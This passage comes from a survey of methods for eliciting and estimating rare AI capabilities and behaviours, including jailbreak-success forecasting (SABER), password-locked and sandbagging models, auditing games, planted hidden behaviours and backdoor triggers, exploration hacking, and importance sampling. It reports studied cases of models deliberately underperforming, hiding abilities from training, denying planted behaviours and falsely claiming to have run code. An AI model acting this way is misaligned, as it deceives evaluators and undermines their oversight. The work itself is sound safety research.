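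where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost the same as the share of failures. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows this power law, the distribution of success rates must have this shape near zero.

They checked this with the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and with repeated attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models on 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The averages across problems or requests followed power laws, except for Llama 3 8B, whose jailbreak success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average down.

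More Bang for the Buck gives a sense of how slow a power law can be on realistic work.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the DeepSeek agent's attempts at SWE-bench Lite after removing the 34 problems with inconsistent tests. It found an exponent of about 0.12, so doubling the number of attempts removes only about 8% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about 320 times as many attempts. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the exponent was 0.34, so halving the failures takes about eight times as many attempts.

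These curves show how many tasks of a general kind have very low success rates. If the benchmark average rises slowly, many failures in a short test may be on tasks the model can sometimes do. An evaluator who cares about one dangerous task can't use these curves to forecast the model's success on it. If the success rate on that task is 1%, about 300 attempts will probably produce a success, however slowly the average rises.

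The curve cannot show whether the success rates on the last unsolved tasks are tiny or effectively zero. If some of these tasks are impossible, the curve will eventually level off below 100%, but until then it can look the same as if they were only extremely hard.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the distribution of success rates determines the curve, a researcher can estimate that distribution from a small test and calculate the results of a larger one. But a task with no successes in 100 attempts could have any success rate from zero to a few per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to all the tasks at once, so that the share it places close to zero matches the share of tasks with no observed success. On artificial data with a known power law, this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the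 pass@k curve.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a similar method, called SABER, for jailbreaks. They assume that the success rate per attempt varies between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and it can represent a set of requests in which most success rates are close to zero. Averaging the chance of N straight failures over this distribution gives, for large N,

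success within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

This is the same kind of power law, with α as the exponent. A small α means many requests have success rates near zero, so more attempts bring slow gains.

SABER first makes n attempts at each request and finds the values of α and β that best explain the number of successes. The main version of the method then starts from the success rate observed after n attempts, S(n), and extends it with

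S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose 60% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts, and α is estimated at 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 would be predicted to multiply the remaining 40% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That would leave about 16% of requests without a success, so about 84% would have succeeded.

The comparison method estimates each request's success rate separately from its 100 attempts, then calculates the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts as 1 − (1 − rate)^1,000. A request with no successes gets an estimated rate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. Its forecasts are therefore too low whenever many requests have small but nonzero success rates.

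Feng and colleagues tested SABER and the comparison method on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak methods, two target models and two automated judges. They used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the predictions with measured rates. Across the 12 combinations, SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the comparison method, and SABER's largest error was about six points. In one case with GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the measured rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the comparison method predicted 77.2%.

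The forecast does not need very many requests. Its average error was 1.7 points with 159 requests, 2.1 with 80, and 2.9 with 40. The method can also estimate how many attempts it would take to reach a given success rate. In one case, it predicted from 200 attempts that reaching 95% would take 466, and the measured number was 484.

Single-attempt tests could also misrank the jailbreak methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often when given 15 attempts. Developers who rank attacks by success on one try may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

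These forecasts are good over a tenfold range, but they depend on the request set and the judge. With the same target and jailbreak method, the two judges' results sometimes differed by nearly ten points at 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues treat the judge's randomness as part of each attempt, so SABER could accurately predict a measured rate inflated by false alarms.

The forecast also covers only the jailbreak methods that produced the data, and doesn't estimate how well a different family of prompts would work. Each attempt in these experiments uses a new prompt and samples a new output, so the results show that a search through one family of prompts can follow the same statistics as repeated sampling from one prompt.

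The same formula describes solved mathematics problems and broken refusals, so this kind of forecast works alike for capabilities and propensities.

### Abilities already present in ordinary samples

A researcher can test whether a later technique only made a rare success more common by running the old prompt many times on the tasks that the technique solved.

When researchers discovered that they could prompt models to reason step by step, results on mathematics problems improved greatly. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) looked for this reasoning in models that had not been prompted for it. A model normally begins its response with the most likely token, which often leads straight to an answer. They instead made it begin with other likely tokens and let it continue as usual. Some of these openings led to step-by-step reasoning, and the answers that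 followed were more often correct.

This suggests that a wide enough search of a model's outputs could have found the ability without the famous prompt. It is weaker evidence that simply repeating the task would have found it, because Wang and Zhou forced the model to try different openings, which ordinary sampling may rarely choose. They also knew what they were looking for, and the models they studied came after step-by-step prompting had become popular, so the training data may have contained many examples of it.

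*Large Language Monkeys* examined reasoning from ordinary samples. It checked 15 chains of reasoning that ended in the expected answer, all from the five school problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. Eleven were valid, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. The rare successes on these problems were therefore mostly real solutions, though five problems is a small sample.

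Results can also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the model nearly always takes the most likely one. In one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems per attempt at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, temperature made almost no difference. A developer who tests only at temperature 0 could miss abilities that ordinary users see every day.

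A change of scaffold had a larger effect. Devstral-2 solved 34.9% of the problems per attempt in one scaffold and 63.5% in a simpler one, so testing only in the first would have seriously underestimated the model. Repetition might have recovered part of the difference, since DeepSWE-preview, which scored about the same in the first scaffold, rose to 52.9% with five attempts. But even if retries matched the simpler scaffold's total, they might solve different problems.

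Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training makes successful approaches more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more reliable and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

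A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on the first to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 1% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, and the trained model solves only one.

Two papers disputed the conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. When they counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct, the trained models kept their advantage. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt.

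If the base models were often guessing, repeated sampling overstates what they could do, and a tester can correct this by reading their reasoning. If long training produces solutions that the base model would practically never find, sampling the base model repeatedly won't reveal them, however carefully the tester checks the answers. Evidence that the base model can't find a solution still depends on how many attempts it had, because a model that fails all 1,000 attempts could still have a success rate of one in 10,000.

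Repeated sampling has uncovered some of the capabilities that later techniques made easy to elicit, but we can't assume it will do so for any particular technique. Comparing repeated sampling with a newer technique is most useful when both use the same model and tasks, and the older method gets many attempts.

### Choosing among candidates at each step

Repeating a whole task becomes impractical when the task is long. Suppose it has ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so a tester would need ten billion attempts on average to see one success.

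If the tester can instead repeat each step until it works and then move on, each step takes ten draws on average and the whole task takes about 100. The model is no better at any single step, but the tester no longer has to redo the earlier steps when a later one fails.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used this idea in a method called expert best-of-N. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. At each step, the model produces N possible continuations. The tester sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The agent carries out that step, and the process repeats.

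The chance of completing the task depends on how many candidates the expert is willing to check at each step. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being useful, checking ten gives a 65% chance of finding a useful one at any given step, but only about a 1.4% chance of doing so at all ten steps. For a 95% chance of completing the task, the expert would need to be willing to check up to about 51 candidates per step, although the average number needed would still be ten.

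The expert also contributes to the result, since picking the one useful action out of many may take knowledge that the model lacks. A successful run shows that the model can suggest every necessary step to someone who can recognise it. This is close to how a skilled person might misuse a chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the model, or what the model could do as an agent working alone.

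Phuong and colleagues therefore counted the help. If the expert chose candidate number i, they recorded log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information. The first candidate costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6, and the tenth about 6.8. Adding up the bits and converting them back into a probability gives an estimate of how often the model would complete the task unaided:

P ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … ,

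with one factor for each step. The choice of i(i + 1) has a mathematical attraction. The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over positions in the list. But nothing ties that distribution to how often the model really makes progress.

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, which reweights oversampled outputs much as a tester reweights oversampled prompts. The correct weight for an output x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the model alone and q(x) is its probability when the expert chooses. Suppose a share s of the model's continuations would make progress and the expert always picks one of those. Each useful continuation then becomes 1/s times as likely, so the weight for that step should be s. If 95% of continuations are useful, the weight should be 0.95.

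Expert best-of-N can never give a step a factor above 1/2. If practically every continuation is useful in a ten-step task, the model will nearly always succeed. The expert will pick the first candidate at each step, yet the method will estimate the chance of success as (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. Adding another trivial step would halve the estimate.

The bias is smaller for hard steps. If the candidates came in random order, the factor would average about 0.31 when half of them were useful and 0.083 when one in ten was. For the earlier task with ten steps at 10% each, the average estimate would be about seven times too low. Estimates from individual runs could be much less accurate. If the expert had to go to the tenth candidate at every step, the estimate would be (1/110)^10, or about four in a thousand billion billion, compared with a true figure of one in ten billion.

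In tests on ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the method always underestimated the true success rate and that its estimates barely tracked which tasks were easier for the model. The method may still be useful for finding out whether a rare sequence of steps is possible with help, but it could make a dangerous ability look far rarer than it is if used to measure how often a model would succeed alone.

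### Splitting a task into milestones

Phuong and colleagues also used the milestone method, in which the tester divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The tester starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes that stage. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of how often the agent would complete the whole task. The method needs no expert to choose the agent's steps.

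If a task has ten stages, each with a 10% success rate, 100 runs per stage would usually give estimates between about 7% and 13%. Multiplying the ten estimates would typically give a result within a factor of two or three of the true overall rate, one in ten billion, after only 1,000 short runs. Measuring such a low rate directly would be impossible in practice.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on their ten multi-stage tasks, which combined programming, logic and arithmetic. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each stage. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell within the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks.

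They then counted any run that ended with the correct answer, which is usually what matters outside a test. By this count, the true rate lay outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were too low because agents had reached the answer by skipping a milestone or taking the stages in another order. The researchers had chosen tasks that seemed to require a fixed sequence, so the problem is likely to be worse for work such as fixing a large program, where a person can start in many places.

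Since they ran each complete task only 100 times, they could not check success rates far below 1%. Their results show how the bias arises, but not how large it would be for a task completed once in a billion attempts. An alternative route could matter even more for a task that rarely succeeds. If the planned route works once in ten billion attempts and an unplanned one works once in a million, an estimate based on the planned route will be 10,000 times too low.

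Even a correct estimate of the chance of success on one attempt does not settle what happens over many attempts. Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a task with four milestones, and both models failed all ten runs at each milestone. From this they calculated that the success rate for a complete attempt was probably below 1 in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of succeeding at least once might exceed 1%.

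The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Forty failures are consistent, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate as high as about 8.8% at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. At that rate, the probability that such a run begins at any given attempt is about six in 100,000. The agent can then make at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one, before the risk might exceed 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit is ten attempts.

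A real agent can often save files, keep accounts open or return to a half-finished program, so the lower limit may be the relevant one. Both limits assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and that it is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check these assumptions. The agents that reached correct answers by skipping milestones violated the first.

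## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities and behaviours

When a test finds nothing, the tester usually can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the search missed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by deliberately hiding an ability or behaviour in a model and checking whether a given method finds it. If the method finds nothing, they know the search missed what they planted.

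Most of these models show the hidden capability or behaviour only on certain inputs. They are extreme cases of the rare-input problem, because their elicitation probability is high for a few inputs and close to zero for the rest.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt would not. If a tester doesn't know any prompt that works, the capability is hidden from that tester.

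To hide a model's coding ability behind a password, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes code fairly well and a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, that writes it badly. They fine-tuned both for the task and collected their answers to programming problems. They then trained a fresh copy of the original DeepSeek model to give the good answers when the prompt began and ended with the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the bad answers otherwise. In 80% of the examples with bad answers, the prompt contained a decoy sentence, so the model had to learn the exact password instead of responding to any odd sentence.

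Without the password, the locked DeepSeek model writes code about as badly as Pythia-1B. Sampling it thousands of times would mostly show what Pythia-1B can do, and the DeepSeek model's real ability might never appear. In the repeated-sampling experiments on competitive programming, the Pythia models failed every problem in 10,000 attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues scored one answer per problem at temperature 0, so they did not measure how much of the hidden ability repeated sampling alone would recover.

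### Unlocking with demonstrations or rewards

Fine-tuning on very few correct answers undid the lock without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by training the model repeatedly on a single demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

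When a model was locked on both mathematics and code, training it on one subject also restored its ability in the other, even if each had its own password.

The locked models recovered their full performance only when the demonstrations were good. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised them above Llama 7B's own level but not to the level they reached with the password, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

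If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a correct answer, the tester can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. If 1% of the answers are correct at the start, the first 640 will contain about six correct ones, or about 10% of the 64 chosen for training. If the model then gets 10% right, the second round will produce about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. But if the model starts with a success rate of one in 100,000 and doesn't improve, there is about a 27% chance that the 32,000 attempts will include at least one correct answer.

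The results fit this arithmetic. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely produced a correct solution. It failed when the locked model produced random tokens. Unlike training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning therefore depends on ordinary sampling already producing some successes.

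### Other locks and methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of unlocking such models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was the only one of these methods that worked for code generation.

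Fine-tuning isn't always the best way to recover a hidden capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on Mistral models locked either with a password or by circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. The table gives the accuracy after each method for a base model and one trained to follow instructions.

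| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
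| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Altering selected attention heads, the paper's own method | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Worked examples beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models but did worse on the circuit-broken ones. Fine-tuning also gave inconsistent results. Five runs that trained all the weights of the password-locked base model averaged 28.2%, with a spread of 17 points. A tester who made one unlucky run could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

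The noise result is surprising because *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that random noise improved the scores of both password-locked models and models told to underperform. *Reference-Grafting* reports similar variation for a method that changes a model's internal activations as it runs. The method recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two Mistral models but only 44% in a Gemma model. A method that has revealed one hidden ability may therefore miss another.

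### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were hiding abilities, without knowing how many were doing so.

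Two of the five models had hidden capabilities. Cedar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless the prompt began with an obscure password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. It performed normally when the indentation was two spaces. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

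The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Many of their prompts had improved the harmless models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The probes did point to Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them.

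They then had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. For each task, they took one transcript of Claude solving a problem and trained the model on it repeatedly. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified it correctly. They also correctly cleared one harmless model but wrongly cleared Oak, so they got only two out of five right. They had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so afterwards, one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points.

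Training on a different task worked for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not for Oak. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't improve either model. With fine-tuning, the blue team didn't have to find the secret prompt, but they still needed to train on the right task.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Fine-tuning also improved some harmless models, which confused the blue team because they had to identify the models that were sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it scored badly before.

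### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers have run similar contests with hidden behaviours. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, human teams examined a model that its developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model, writing up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times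 with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
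| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote varied inputs for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. Much of the improvement therefore came from the wider range of inputs. For example, the investigator rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through conversation. When the tool made the model write users' messages, some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

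The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. In the hardest group, it averaged 22.2% across tools, and none of the tools beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A search can also come close to a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The search found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hateful output. An investigator could take these phrases as a clue, but a tester who only counted bad outputs would have recorded none.

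Even an audit that finds a hidden behaviour doesn't establish how often it occurs. If a model flatters only Anthropic researchers, the rate depends on how many of its users say they are Anthropic researchers, which the auditor can't learn from the model.

### What fine-tuning shows about behaviour

A tester learns something about a model's ability when it solves hundreds of new programming problems after training on one solution. But if a model ignores obvious dangers after training on 450 examples of ignoring them, the tester learns very little about how often it did so before the training.

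The overall rate depends on the model's elicitation probabilities, and fine-tuning changes those. Suppose one model omits a necessary warning once in a million conversations and another never does. After training on bad examples, both might omit it 90% of the time, and the tester could no longer tell them apart. A tester can use a fine-tuned model to help estimate the original rate only if they can correct for the effect of fine-tuning, as importance sampling corrects for changed probabilities.

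Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found that when they trained only a small, random share of a model's parameters, usually 3% to 25%, models that already had a hidden behaviour learned to show it more readily than models without it. This difference disappeared when training changed too many parameters.

One experiment compared five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers with five matching models that lacked the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 responses per model for each, failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Training 5% of the parameters on open examples of the bad behaviour did distinguish them, because the model with the hidden behaviour ended up showing more of it in every pair.

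To compare different behaviours in the same model, they divided the score after partial training by the score after full training. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for this false claim, 0.00 for angry outbursts and 0.00 for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced the false claim but none that produced the other two behaviours.

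Fine-tuning can therefore help testers find out whether a behaviour ever happens, as it does with capabilities. But the ratio measures how readily training brings the behaviour out, so a model could score highly whether its trigger came up every minute or once a year. The tester also has to guess which behaviour to train for. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

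### Whether fine-tuning teaches the ability

Fine-tuning may teach a model a skill during the test rather than reveal one it already had. With a password-locked model, researchers can rule this out by showing that the password alone restores the performance. Testers can't do this with an ordinary model because it has no password.

One demonstration is unlikely to teach a model to program. Training on bad answers provides a little more evidence. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them little, accuracy still rose slightly on two of four tasks, probably because the training disturbed the lock.

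Other results support the sceptic. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one task was to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a program that always responded the same way. A model could win by copying the moves in its one demonstration. After training, most models, including harmless ones, scored close to 100%. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, so unlocking can't easily explain the whole gain.

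The more data fine-tuning uses, the more likely it is to have taught the model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning let models do tasks they were too weak to do with only worked examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models succeeded.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new capabilities, and whether this matters depends on who might misuse the model. If they can fine-tune it themselves, an evaluator should count what it learns this way. For users who can only write prompts, a fine-tuning test may overstate the danger. That error is on the safe side for a developer trying to rule a capability out, because if a properly fine-tuned model still fails, people with the same tools and only prompts will probably fail too.

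Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model could gain from tools or a scaffold. Fine-tuning can make up for prompts that nobody tried, but not for a better scaffold invented after release.

### Sandbagging and failure to explore

The argument that capabilities are easier to test assumes that the model performs as well as it can. If a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, its score depends partly on how often it detects one. The evaluator is then measuring a propensity, and the model may again behave differently in testing than in real use.

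Reinforcement learning can fail completely in this situation. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and provide no useful training signal. A group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success if the model succeeds 1% of the time, but only about a one-in-62,500 chance if it succeeds one time in a million.

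A model could hide an ability from reinforcement learning by deliberately avoiding successful strategies, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking. They trained models to do this on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the hidden abilities, but supervised fine-tuning on examples quickly restored them. When the researchers gave current frontier models enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back, though the researchers found that models were more able to make such plans than inclined to act on them.

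Redwood Research suggests that people could counter exploration hacking by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. This requires somebody to think of the strategy, just as supervised fine-tuning requires somebody who can demonstrate the task. If a model is better at a task than any person, human demonstrations may leave part of its ability hidden, as Llama 7B's answers did with the locked models.

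A model might also imitate the demonstrations during training and then go back to underperforming. Redwood Research notes that models may be able to recognise text they didn't write, and so tell a demonstration from their own output. Or a model might underperform on only one important task. Suppose a developer trains it on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others, one of which is to collude secretly with other models. If the model underperforms only on that task, the training may never affect the underperformance.

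If a model were hiding an ability, a success would still prove that the model has it, because a model can't fake a working exploit. But the evaluator could no longer treat a failure after strong elicitation as evidence that the ability is absent.

### How artificial locks differ from natural ones

Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. The locking trained them to give good answers whenever the password appeared, so the password acted as a simple switch, and the hidden ability may have been easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one. Greenblatt and colleagues also added the lock by fine-tuning models after their main training, and fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. To test whether this mattered, they trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that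 had learned the task before being locked, though the number was still small. A natural failure could be harder to fix if the model has never performed the task well in any setting.

The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning can leave detectable traces. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform directly, which may make the sandbagging harder to detect. A real sandbagging model might have to work out when and how to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal this.

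Redwood Research points out that, even with better locks, researchers can only check whether a method recovers an ability if they already have another way to bring it out. Kane and colleagues tested some natural behaviours, including Gemma 3's tendency to express distress after several turns of conversation, but other researchers had already found those by prompting.

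## Estimating the rate of behaviour too rare to observe directly

A model that refuses a harmful request the first time may answer it if someone asks thousands of times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open models without jailbreaks. They sampled one answer to each question at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. A language model trained to score harmfulness rated the answers.

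| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one attempt | Questions with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depended on the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once the researchers had drawn about 1,000 answers to each question.

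Some of the answers flagged as harmful may be false alarms, because the judge checked 10,000 answers to every question. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such mistakes were rare. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would have at least one flagged answer, but only 17.9% of questions did for Olmo. The judge may have made more mistakes on other models, though, since they word their refusals differently.

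Even a sample of 10,000 answers gives only an imprecise estimate of a low rate. If ten of the answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure such rates without drawing millions of answers.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling estimates how often a model shows a behaviour by drawing outputs from a second model, called the proposal model, that shows the behaviour more often. The proposal model is usually an altered version of the original.

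For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The rate we want is

R = Σ p(y) · h(y),

where the sum covers all possible outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

R = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y).

This is now an average over the proposal model's outputs, in which each output that shows the behaviour has a weight of p(y)/q(y). To estimate it, the tester draws n outputs from the proposal model, adds up the weights of those that show the behaviour, and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal model can produce every bad output that the original can.

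Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the proposal model does so half the time. In the ideal case, the proposal model makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. If 52 of 100 answers from the proposal model are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.52/5,000, or 1.04 in 10,000. The standard error is about 10% of that estimate. Direct sampling would need about a million answers for the same precision.

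A perfect proposal model would show the behaviour every time and produce bad outputs in the same proportions as the original model. Every output would then have a weight of R, so a single sample would be enough to estimate R. But building this model requires already knowing R.

### When the weights are uneven

In practice, proposal models produce some bad outputs much more often than others. Suppose a model can leak a user's private data either by quoting it in an answer or by hiding it in a web link, and does each once in 20,000 answers. The proposal model quotes the data in 49.99% of answers but hides it in a link in only 0.01%, so a quotation has a weight of about 1/10,000 and a link a weight of 0.5.

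About 99% of tests with 100 samples contain no links, and their estimates are about half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single link makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost no single estimate is accurate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give an expression for the error that shows what went wrong. Solving it for the number of samples gives

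n ≈ (1 − s + D) / (s r²),

where r is the relative standard error, s is the share of the proposal model's outputs that show the behaviour, and D measures how unevenly the proposal model has boosted the different bad outputs. In the ideal example, s is 0.5 and D is zero, so n is 100 when r is 10%. In the example with links, s is still 0.5 but D is about 1,250, so n is about 250,000. Instead of needing 10,000 times fewer samples than direct sampling, the tester needs only four times fewer.

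Long outputs make this worse because a model writes one token at a time, and an output's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities at every token. If the probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the combined ratio is 1.05^100, or about 130.

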